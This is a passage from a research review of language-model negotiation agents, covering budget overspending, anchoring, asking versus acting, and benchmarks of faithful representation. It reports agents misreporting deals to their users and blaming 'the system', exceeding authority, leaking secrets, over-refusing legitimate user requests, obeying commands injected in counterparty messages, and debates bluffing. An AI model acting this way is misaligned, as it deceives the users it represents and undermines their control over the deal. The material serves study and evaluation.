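The opposite mistake is to treat a limit as the goal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy and sell real products, from electronics to houses, at prices taken from the market. The buyer's prompt contained the retail price, a budget, and instructions to get the lowest price it could and reject anything above the budget. The seller's prompt gave the wholesale cost as a floor. Each pair of models negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

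At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have walked away, but some agreed to a deal. Across all budgets, the share of deals that exceeded the buyer's limit ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest open model in the main comparison. The share of sales below cost ranged from 0.3% to 7.9%. No buyer overspent when the budget was at least the retail price.

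When budgets were generous, agents tended to accept the first price that fell within them, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money can agree only to low prices. But several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though it was in their prompt. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller quoted a price close to it. The prompt had advised buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary.

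An agent with a utility function can't make this mistake because its utility rises as the price falls, and the budget only sets the highest price it will accept. In a prompt, the goal and the budget are both written as sentences, and only the budget includes a number.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on three small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in the talks, against their instructions.

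Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much money users lose by having a weaker agent. They compared 39 negotiations that every tested pair of models had completed. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers among the nine, negotiated against itself, the buyer got a discount of 6.1%. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than this baseline price, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. As in Project Deal, users with weaker agents did worse, but here sellers lost much more than buyers. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their rates of overspending are weak evidence about current models.

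### When the prompt contains the payoffs

Walmart already uses language-model agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu tested nine more recent models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a simulated supply chain, where a buyer who knows the likely demand for a product negotiates the quantity and payment with a seller who doesn't. The prompts included the exact formulas for each side's profit, so an agent could calculate what any contract was worth to its user.

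The experiment removes the uncertainty about the user to test the bargaining alone. In 9,840 negotiations, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25. When each round of delay reduced the value of a deal, the extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the possible profit.

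Even when given the formulas, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest models. Liang and Xu conclude that firms using models below a certain level of capability need a program that checks each contract's profit before the agent signs.

That remedy is easy to apply when the profit formula is known. For the bakery, a program could check a contract only against the owner's paragraph, so it couldn't tell that €400 for 24 months without insurance is worse than no deal for two of the three possible owners. Likewise, the strongest models' perfect record shows that they can apply a utility function they have been given, but not how well they can infer one.

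How the profit was split depended partly on which company had made the model. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The stronger model usually got more when both came from the same company, but not reliably when they came from different ones. Alibaba's strongest model, for example, was the weakest seller when it faced strong models from the other two companies. A user who gives the same instructions to two products may therefore get noticeably different terms.

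Each side's patience, as stated in the prompt, had the largest influence on the division and accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain. In ordinary bargaining theory, patience is a fact about the person, given by the discount factor δ. With a delegated agent, one discount factor reflects how much the user actually loses from delay, and another appears in the agent's prompt, where the user can set it freely. Liang and Xu found that choosing the discount factor in the prompt well raised the user's real payoff, and that the best setting depended on the role and the model.

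An accurate description of the user is not always the best instruction. If a bakery owner tells the agent that she needs to rent a van by Friday, the agent may concede quickly. If she says there is no hurry, it may get a lower rent, or it may miss the deadline. An agent that knew the deadline and kept it from the rental company would avoid both problems, but it would need to distinguish what is true of the user from what it should reveal.

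### Opening prices and verbal priorities

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received their users' preferences in words. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery time and warranty. The researchers scored the deals using random weights drawn for each side. Instead of these weights, the preference section of each prompt listed every item as critical, important or flexible. Some agents also received a similar list of the other side's priorities.

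In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price mentioned, but only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If the agents were pursuing their users' interests effectively, the price should have been lower when the buyer cared more about price and higher when the seller did.

The researchers see this as a failure of strategy, and other results support that view. Agents that knew the other side's priorities usually identified them correctly, but often gave way on those points without getting anything in return. When only the seller had this information, its normalised utility fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those that kept it. A template that made agents write down what they would give and what they wanted in exchange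 did not make deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B. The broad pattern reappeared with DeepSeek-R1, except that its buyers also tended to accommodate the other side.

The verbal lists probably also explain part of the result. Two buyers whose weights on price differed but fell under the same heading received the same words about price, so their agents had no reason to bargain differently. Giving another group of agents the exact weights would have shown how much of the failure came from the wording rather than the bargaining. The researchers also observed the opening prices instead of setting them at random, so some other feature of a negotiation, such as which side named a price first, could have influenced both the opening and final prices.

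An anchor is likely to have more influence when the agent has no figure of its own. The van agent can't tell from "a good rent" whether €450 is good. If the company opens at €500, a reduction to €450 looks like a success, although the owner may have seen the same van advertised for €400. Asking the owner for a figure before the talks takes one question and gives the agent something to compare the company's opening price with.

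### Acting, asking and relaxing a constraint

An agent with an incomplete instruction has to decide whether the gap matters. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, define when it does. For each complete set of preferences p that fits what the user has said, let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions. The agent then looks for actions that are acceptable in every case:

R = ⋂ₚ Γ(p)

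If R contains an action, the agent should take it without asking. If R is empty but each p allows some action, the agent should ask the question that distinguishes the cases. If the user's requirements rule out every action, no answer about preferences will help, so the agent should propose the least burdensome permitted change to the requirements and an action that would satisfy the changed requirements.

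All three situations can arise with the van. While the company's three offers are open, no single contract is best for all three possible owners, so the agent should ask. If the company withdraws the first two offers, every possible owner prefers the remaining one (0.63, 0.57 or 0.78) to keeping the old van (0.4), so the agent should accept even though the weights are as uncertain as before. If the owner insists on at most €400 a month, at most 12 months and insurance, and the company can't offer all three, the agent should say so and suggest, for example, raising the monthly limit to €450.

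The rule for acting resembles the zero-value lemma, under which a question is worthless if no answer would change the plan. They differ when an answer could change the plan, because the rule by Li and colleagues doesn't consider probabilities or the drawbacks of asking. An agent following it has to ask however unlikely or unimportant the difference is. Suppose the agent is choosing between the second and third offers and is 90% sure that its owner has the first set of weights, with the second set as the only alternative. The best contract still depends on the owner, so the agent must ask under the rule, but the answer would raise expected utility only from 0.624 to 0.649. If asking lowers utility by more than 0.025, the agent should accept the third offer without asking.

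Methods based on the value of information, however, have usually taken the set of possible deals as fixed, so they have no equivalent of relaxing a constraint. The benchmark also supplies the permitted changes and their costs, which a negotiator would have to find out. The van agent, for example, doesn't know whether the owner would rather pay more or stay longer, so it may have to ask before it can make a sensible proposal. It also can't be certain that the requirements are impossible to meet, because its only evidence is the company's refusal.

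One study tested four models on 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and forming stable matches. The tasks came in pairs that contained the same kind of uncertainty, but only one of the two called for asking a question or changing a constraint. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs.

Nearly all its errors were unnecessary interventions. It was wrong in 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, and in less than 1% of those where it should have intervened. Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same tendency, with error rates of 22% and 4%. These models are evidently better at detecting that something is missing than at working out that it makes no difference.

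The agents in *ACCORD* had the opposite fault and seldom consulted their users. The models were older, and the tasks differed. A shopping agent has to come up with the option of asking on its own while it searches, whereas these prompts listed asking as one of the possible answers. An agent that doesn't estimate the value of a question could plausibly ask too often or too rarely, depending on how its task is worded.

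Wording had a large effect even within the benchmark. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right 76.7% of the time with the original prompts and 98.3% when the prompt spelled out exactly what an answer had to contain. The other two models in that comparison also improved. The prompt, rather than a lasting limit of the models, therefore caused many of the unnecessary interventions. Designers can correct this fairly easily, but a model's record with one prompt may be a poor predictor of how often it will bother users with another.

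### Adding an explicit calculation

Several systems leave part of the calculation to conventional software. In *ASTRA* (2025), the language model interprets the opponent's behaviour, calls a linear-programming solver to generate offers, and chooses among them by considering several bargaining tactics. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes agents that make every offer in a fixed format and use ordinary language alongside it. Separating the two lets a program check an offer before the other side receives it.

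Leaving the offers entirely to a formula can work badly. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) examined a buyer called OG-Narrator, whose offers start at half the budget and change in equal steps. When the budget was far from the seller's cost, or the seller was impatient, the talks dragged on and often failed. Agents given only a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning settled too quickly. The paper's own method lets the language model choose the offers but gives it feedback based on utility. Its negotiations were shorter than OG-Narrator's and longer than those of the agents given only the standard prompt.

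*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar advantage with later models, including GPT-5.1. Buyers that had to estimate costs and calculate economic measures as they bargained reached more deals than buyers using either alternative, and their deals were better by the paper's own measure. Stronger models benefited more from the method.

A solver needs numbers for the user's preferences, though, and the bakery owner's paragraph contains none. A language model could propose several utility functions that fit the paragraph, like the three in the table, and an ordinary program could then calculate the best offer and the value of each question. The weak point would be turning words into weights, because if the model misread "we'd like insurance", the program would still receive a precise figure. The Inspire experiments could be used to test that step.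 A language model could turn the musician's written priorities into points, as the students did, and the researchers' error formula would measure how far those points were from the true ones.

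## Does a good deal show that the agent represented its user faithfully?

An agent that translated the owner's paragraph into weights perfectly could still bargain badly, mislead the leasing company or misdescribe the contract to the owner. To represent a user faithfully, an agent must get a good deal and also bargain, speak and report in ways the user would authorise if fully informed. Most of the experiments described so far measured only part of this, usually the utility of the deal.

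### Passing one test and failing another

Judging whether an agent represented its user faithfully involves at least seven separate tests. The user model should rank the bids correctly and accurately estimate how much the user values each one. The deal should be better for the user than no deal, and not much worse than an agent with full knowledge would have obtained. The agent should also tell the truth about its user's position, report honestly to the user and get the user's consent to the final terms.

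In each row below, an agent leasing the van passes one test and fails another. In every row except the first, the owner has the weights and scores from the first example, and ending without a deal is worth 0.4.

| Passes | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | Correct magnitudes | The agent uses additive scores, but the owner's true utilities are their squares. |
| Correct magnitudes | Little utility lost | The agent accepts €500 for six months with insurance, worth 0.50, when the company would have agreed to a bid worth 0.65. |
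| Little utility lost | Correct order | The agent has the weights wrong, but it opens with the owner's favourite bid and the company accepts. |
| Little utility lost | Better than no deal | The agent accepts €500 for 12 months with insurance, worth 0.35, when walking away was the best it could do. |
| Better than no deal | True statements | The agent gets the rent down to €400 by inventing a rival offer. |
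| True statements | Honest reports | The agent tells the company no lies, but tells the owner that the company refused €400 when it never asked for €400. |
| Consent | Honest reports | The owner approves the contract because the agent's summary wrongly lists insurance. |

Checking the agent's model of the user or the quality of a deal requires knowing the user's true utilities, so most of that evidence comes from simulations. Checking the agent's honesty requires a record of what it said to each side. A real bakery owner often has neither and sees only the contract and the agent's account of how it was negotiated.

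Even when an agent's statements about its user are true, the user must have authorised them. An agent that truthfully tells the company its user would pay €450 may have given away €50 a month.

### What users needed before they could delegate

In their 2017 paper *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked why truly autonomous negotiators had rarely been used in practice. They named three requirements: accurate representation, a long-term perspective and the user's trust.

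To represent users accurately, Baarslag and colleagues wanted agents to ask them the questions most likely to improve the result during the talks. Researchers have since developed good methods for this, but the negotiation experiments used simulated users. Baarslag and colleagues also expected that experts would have to build a formal model of each kind of negotiation, and that this work might become a profession. Language models have made such modelling much less necessary, since a short interview was enough to start an agent trading in Project Deal. But an agent working from a paragraph of text has no formal model that anyone can check its deals against.

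They also warned that people don't judge an agreement by its terms alone, citing a questionnaire by Curhan and colleagues that covers feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship. A utility function over rent, length and insurance can't account for how the agent behaved. If the van belongs to a neighbouring business, for example, the owner may regret a lease with a utility of 0.65 because the agent was rude to the neighbour.

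A long-term perspective would let agents trade favours. Two households that share electricity, for example, could each give way when the other needs power more. In the ANAC leagues from 2021 to 2023, agents learned from earlier negotiations, but that is only a small part of a long-term perspective. Agents would also have to notice when a user's preferences drift, and ask again whenever the expected benefit exceeded the burden. They do not yet do this, as the tests of language models with changing requests showed.

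In their account, trust depends on participation and transparency. The agent should do most of the work but hand decisions back to the user at the right moments. It should also explain in plain terms what might happen, giving a guaranteed range of outcomes when the stakes are low and a measure of risk when they are high. Current agents can easily consult their users and ask for consent, but they have been less successful at explaining the consequences. Participants in Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker model represented them.

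Companies already offer such agents, even though not all these conditions hold. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products in use, including one from Li's employer, Pine AI, that negotiates bills and disputes charges by phone.

### Better payouts and unreliable reports

Pan and colleagues, whose agents obtained higher payouts when they could consult a simulated user, also examined how those agents behaved along the way.

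The two agents always used the same model, and in the main comparison at most one of them had a user. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, who gave instructions, answered questions and approved or rejected the final deal, but could not see the exchange between the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol then searched the transcripts for misbehaviour. An agent misbehaved if it misreported the talks or invented urgency to either its user or the other side, told its user it had done something it hadn't, or offered the other side terms that were not up for negotiation.

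Two further versions separated the effect of the user's presence from the effect of the user's advice. In one, a passive user answered every message with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". In the other, an opening-only user gave real instructions before the first offer and was passive after that.

| Version | Change in payout | Misbehaviour towards the user | Misbehaviour towards the other side |
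|---|---|---|---|
| Active user | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Opening-only user | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | n/a | n/a | 2.6% |

Much of the misbehaviour still occurred when the user said nothing useful and the gain in payout disappeared. In one negotiation with a passive user, the agent promised to make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

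The 14.3% figure shows that agents' reports are unreliable, but not that having a user makes an honest agent dishonest, because agents without a user had nobody to misreport to. The rise from 2.6% to 5.5% in misbehaviour towards the other side is a fairer comparison. Negotiations with a user lasted longer, which gave agents more chances to misbehave, but this explained only about a third of the increase.

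An agent's misbehaviour, of any kind, had almost no correlation with its own payout (at most 0.03), so nobody could have identified the agents that misled their users from the payouts alone. Presenting a flexible preference as fixed, which agents with users did far more often, had a correlation of only 0.08 with payout. The ambition of the opening offer had a correlation of 0.39. Agents that did well seem to have done so mainly by asking for more at the start.

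In one transcript, a user agreed to a deal that the agent had misdescribed. Two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball, and the other side offered the user both hats. The agent told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, and the user told it to accept. The software then attached the actual terms to the request for final approval. The agent had already recognised its mistake in its private reasoning, but it told the user that the system was asking about a different deal. The user refused because the real offer was worth six points, one fewer than the offer the agent had described. The software's copy of the terms protected this user, but a user who sees only the agent's summary doesn't have that protection.

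The researchers also tested four of the models under other arrangements. Letting the user read the whole exchange between the agents did not reduce misbehaviour towards the user (13.9%, against 13.4% in the standard version). Removing the final approval reduced it to 4.3%, probably because agents often misreport a deal when they present it for approval. But users need approval to be able to reject a bad deal, so attaching the exact terms automatically, as the software did here, seems a better remedy.

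The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in 50.0% of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Sonnet 5's payout was only 1.7% higher when it had a user, a difference that could be due to chance.

All the users were simulated and had explicit preferences, and real people may be vaguer, less patient or more suspicious. A language model detected the misbehaviour. The researchers had checked it against one person's labels for 20 transcripts, which it matched well but not perfectly. The payout gains may also shrink as more people use such agents. In five of the seven games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so if both sides had users, both could do better only if more of the talks ended in a deal. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't explain why a user's presence changes behaviour.

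### Measuring diligence

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores the deal separately from how the agent reached it. The agent either schedules a meeting or buys a product, and it knows exactly how much its user values each outcome, so any failure comes from poor bargaining rather than from misjudging the user's preferences.

The score for the deal is the share of the available gain that the agent wins for its user. For a purchase it is

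(B − P) / (B − S)

where P is the price paid, B is the most the buyer would pay and S is the least the seller would accept. If the bakery would pay up to €480 a month and the company would accept €400, a rent of €450 scores 30/80, or about 0.38. The score for diligence is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple rule-based advocate, which gathers information first, opens with a position that favours the user and concedes only after trying better options.

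The four models tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, completed nearly every task. But in the purchases, their scores for the deal clustered near zero, so users paid about the highest price they would tolerate. A benchmark that counted only completed deals would not have shown this.

Together, the two scores give four kinds of result: robust (diligent, with a good deal), lucky (a good deal without diligence), ineffective (diligent, with a poor deal) and negligent (neither). Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of the scheduling tasks. In the purchasing tasks, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95%, while the other three models were ineffective in about 90%. Telling GPT-5.4 to consult every source and press for the best outcome raised its deal score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchasing, but left plenty of room for improvement.

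The near-zero scores partly reflect the set-up, in which the seller always made the first offer and it was always above the buyer's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), both sides submitted offers at the same time, and buyers using Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 53% of the available gain when neither side knew the other's limit. Also, if agents can follow the model advocate's procedure most of the time and still win almost nothing, the procedure may not be a good one against this seller.

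Microsoft also notes that its scores ignore relationships. Pressing a senior colleague for the user's favourite meeting time would raise the score, though the user might prefer to compromise.

### Keeping secrets without refusing to help

Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, tests loyalty under pressure with 75 scenarios in which a user briefs the agent on a task and names facts and limits to keep private. A language model playing the other party then probes, flatters or threatens to leave. The agent can fail by revealing a secret, giving way on price, hinting that its user is desperate, putting a secret in a document it drafts, or exposing a third person's confidential information. It can also fail by refusing a harmless request from its own user, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

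On a core set of 36 scenarios, nine of the 13 models tested failed in at most 19.5% of runs, and GLM-4.6 failed in 46.0%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. The nine better models refused in 14% of runs and leaked secrets in 12%. The three worst refused in 67% and leaked secrets in only 3%, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them as the safest.

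A prompt with seven rules for loyal behaviour reduced the failures of some models. The rules included treating the other party as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify, and making public offers that stop short of the user's private limit. The prompt didn't help the models that refused too much. It also made an agent refuse its own user in 9 of 12 test cases, because the agent mistook the user for the other party. Labelling each message with the sender's role reduced these refusals to 3.

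Li and Shi found that each method they tried reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other, and they regard this trade-off as a structural limit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 36 scenarios and training experiments on models with eight billion parameters. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size to protect their users' information and resist manipulation. Leaks per response fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in single-turn exchanges, and task success rose by up to 11 points. This doesn't look like a fixed trade-off, although keeping a secret for one turn is easier than keeping it through a long conversation.

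### Testing the duties of an agent

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five duties from the American law of agency into checks that a program can carry out. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, such as disputing a medical bill or selling a bicycle. The user sets a limit the agent must never cross and a better threshold at which it may accept an offer without asking. The agent must ask the user before accepting any offer between the two.

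For a faithful success, the agent must reach a deal within its user's limit if one is possible and make no deal otherwise. It must also stay within its authority and keep its user's secrets. The program reports separately whether the agent pursued the available remedies and whether it misstated an offer to its user.

The opponent follows a script, so every model faces the same behaviour. If the agent reveals its user's limit, the opponent offers exactly that limit and stops conceding. A simple rule-based agent achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios and won 0.70 of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, every deal was made at exactly that limit and the gain fell to zero. For two language models, the same sentence reduced the gain by about 0.3 in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit private and still reached a deal.

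Seventeen language models achieved faithful success in 6% to 75% of scenarios. They often respected their client's limit but failed to keep it secret. In one case, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator unless the parties agreed on at least $145, and the provider paid $145.

The models reached 13,755 agreements and breached at least one duty in 48% of them. About 29% of the agreements with a breach were still better for the user than the limit. So in roughly one agreement in seven, the user might have been pleased with the deal even though the agent had exceeded its authority or given away a secret. Even the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, breached a duty in 18% of its agreements.

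Models that reached agreement more often also had higher rates of faithful success (rank correlation 0.90). This is partly due to the design of the scenarios, since nine out of ten require a deal for success. Agreement rates can help compare two products, but a user looking at one contract learns much less from the existence of a deal about whether the agent represented them faithfully.

In 30% of situations, the user tightened their limit after the talks began. Of the agreements that followed, 13% satisfied only the old limit, which is evidence that agents still fail to keep up with changing preferences. Agents also followed commands hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. One agent handed over a passport number and home address because a message described these details as part of an automated compliance check.

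Liu tested remedies on one model. A program designed to block unauthorised acceptances stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't read messages, so it couldn't stop the agent from revealing secrets. The loyalty prompt from PrincipalBench reduced breaches, but it cut the share of scenarios ending in a deal from 59% to 26% and lowered faithful success by seven points.

The script exploits a revealed limit more aggressively than current language models do, so the measured losses are close to a worst case. The tested models were open models with at most 120 billion parameters and used little or no extended reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial agents, but they clearly show that the quality of a deal and the agent's conduct in reaching it need to be checked separately.

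### May an agent bluff about its user's limits?

Liu's main score penalises an agent for revealing its user's true limit, but not for falsely telling the other side that the user can go no further. Pan and colleagues likewise don't treat it as misbehaviour when an agent presents a preference as firmer than it is, because this can be a legitimate tactic.

Suppose the bakery owner would pay up to €450 a month, and the leasing company asks the agent how much the bakery can afford. The agent could decline to answer, argue that similar vans rent for €400 (if that is true), or bluff by saying that €400 is the bakery's absolute limit.

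The case for bluffing rests on loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes loyalty as maximising the benefit to the principal above all else, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal duty to act for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship. If human negotiators routinely bluff, an agent that won't puts its user at a disadvantage. Baarslag and colleagues observe that lawyers may, and to some extent should, lie for their clients, and ask whether agents should do the same. The leasing company has no right to know the owner's limit and presumably expects some posturing. Declining to answer can also suggest that the owner's limit is high, if everybody with a low limit states it.

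Loyalty to the user determines whose interests the agent pursues, but not how it may treat other people along the way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its models to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. A passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* adds that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may keep its opinions to itself. Under these rules, the agent may keep the user's €450 limit secret but may not claim that the limit is €400.

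A bluff can also hurt the user. Suppose the agent could get €450 for 12 months with insurance, worth 0.65, without bluffing. If the company believes the bluff and can afford the lower rent, the deal is worth 0.85. If it believes the bluff but can't afford the lower rent, the talks end and the bakery keeps its old van, worth 0.4. The bluff has to work at least 56% of the time to pay off, before counting any damage to a relationship that will last a year. The agent could back down if the company calls its bluff, but the company would then have less reason to believe anything else it said. This would make good trades harder to find when there are several issues, because each side needs credible information about the other's priorities.

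The experiments offer little evidence that current agents profit from misleading the other side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain over cheap groceries, sometimes with only one side knowing the other's limit. A language model rated how honest the better-informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Yet the better-informed side consistently got the smaller share. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, informed sellers won 29% of the available gain and their uninformed buyers 70%. The informed agents moved towards the ambitious demands of opponents who didn't know how little room there was to bargain.

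No version of that experiment made the agents honest, so it can't show whether they would have done better by telling the truth. It does suggest that training agents to maximise profit is risky. Agents trained this way got better deals but became more dishonest, and when both sides had this training, their combined gain fell.

Some evidence also suggests that making an agent more honest can leave its user worse off. Citing Anthropic's documentation, Li and Shi report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Training that made a model tough without making it dishonest might avoid this loss.

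A user might also worry that an agent willing to deceive the other side will deceive its own user too. Among the eight models Pan and colleagues tested, those that misbehaved most towards their own users generally also misbehaved most towards the other side. But most of the misbehaviour towards the other side was misstatements about the talks, so carelessness could explain the pattern just as well as a general readiness to deceive.

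Baarslag and colleagues propose that users take responsibility for both what the agent should achieve and how it may achieve it. This would stop an agent from bluffing on its own initiative, but a user's permission to bluff doesn't protect the other party. People may also endorse ethical agents in general while wanting an exception for their own. A reasonable default is for the agent to keep the user's limit private and say nothing false about it. Liu's rule-based agent won 0.70 of the available gain this way, although it could not have gained more by lying to its scripted opponent.

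Even someone who accepts bluffing should object when the user has forbidden it, because the agent can't then defend the bluff as loyalty to the user. This happened in the example from Pan and colleagues described earlier, where an agent invented a firm limit against its user's instructions.
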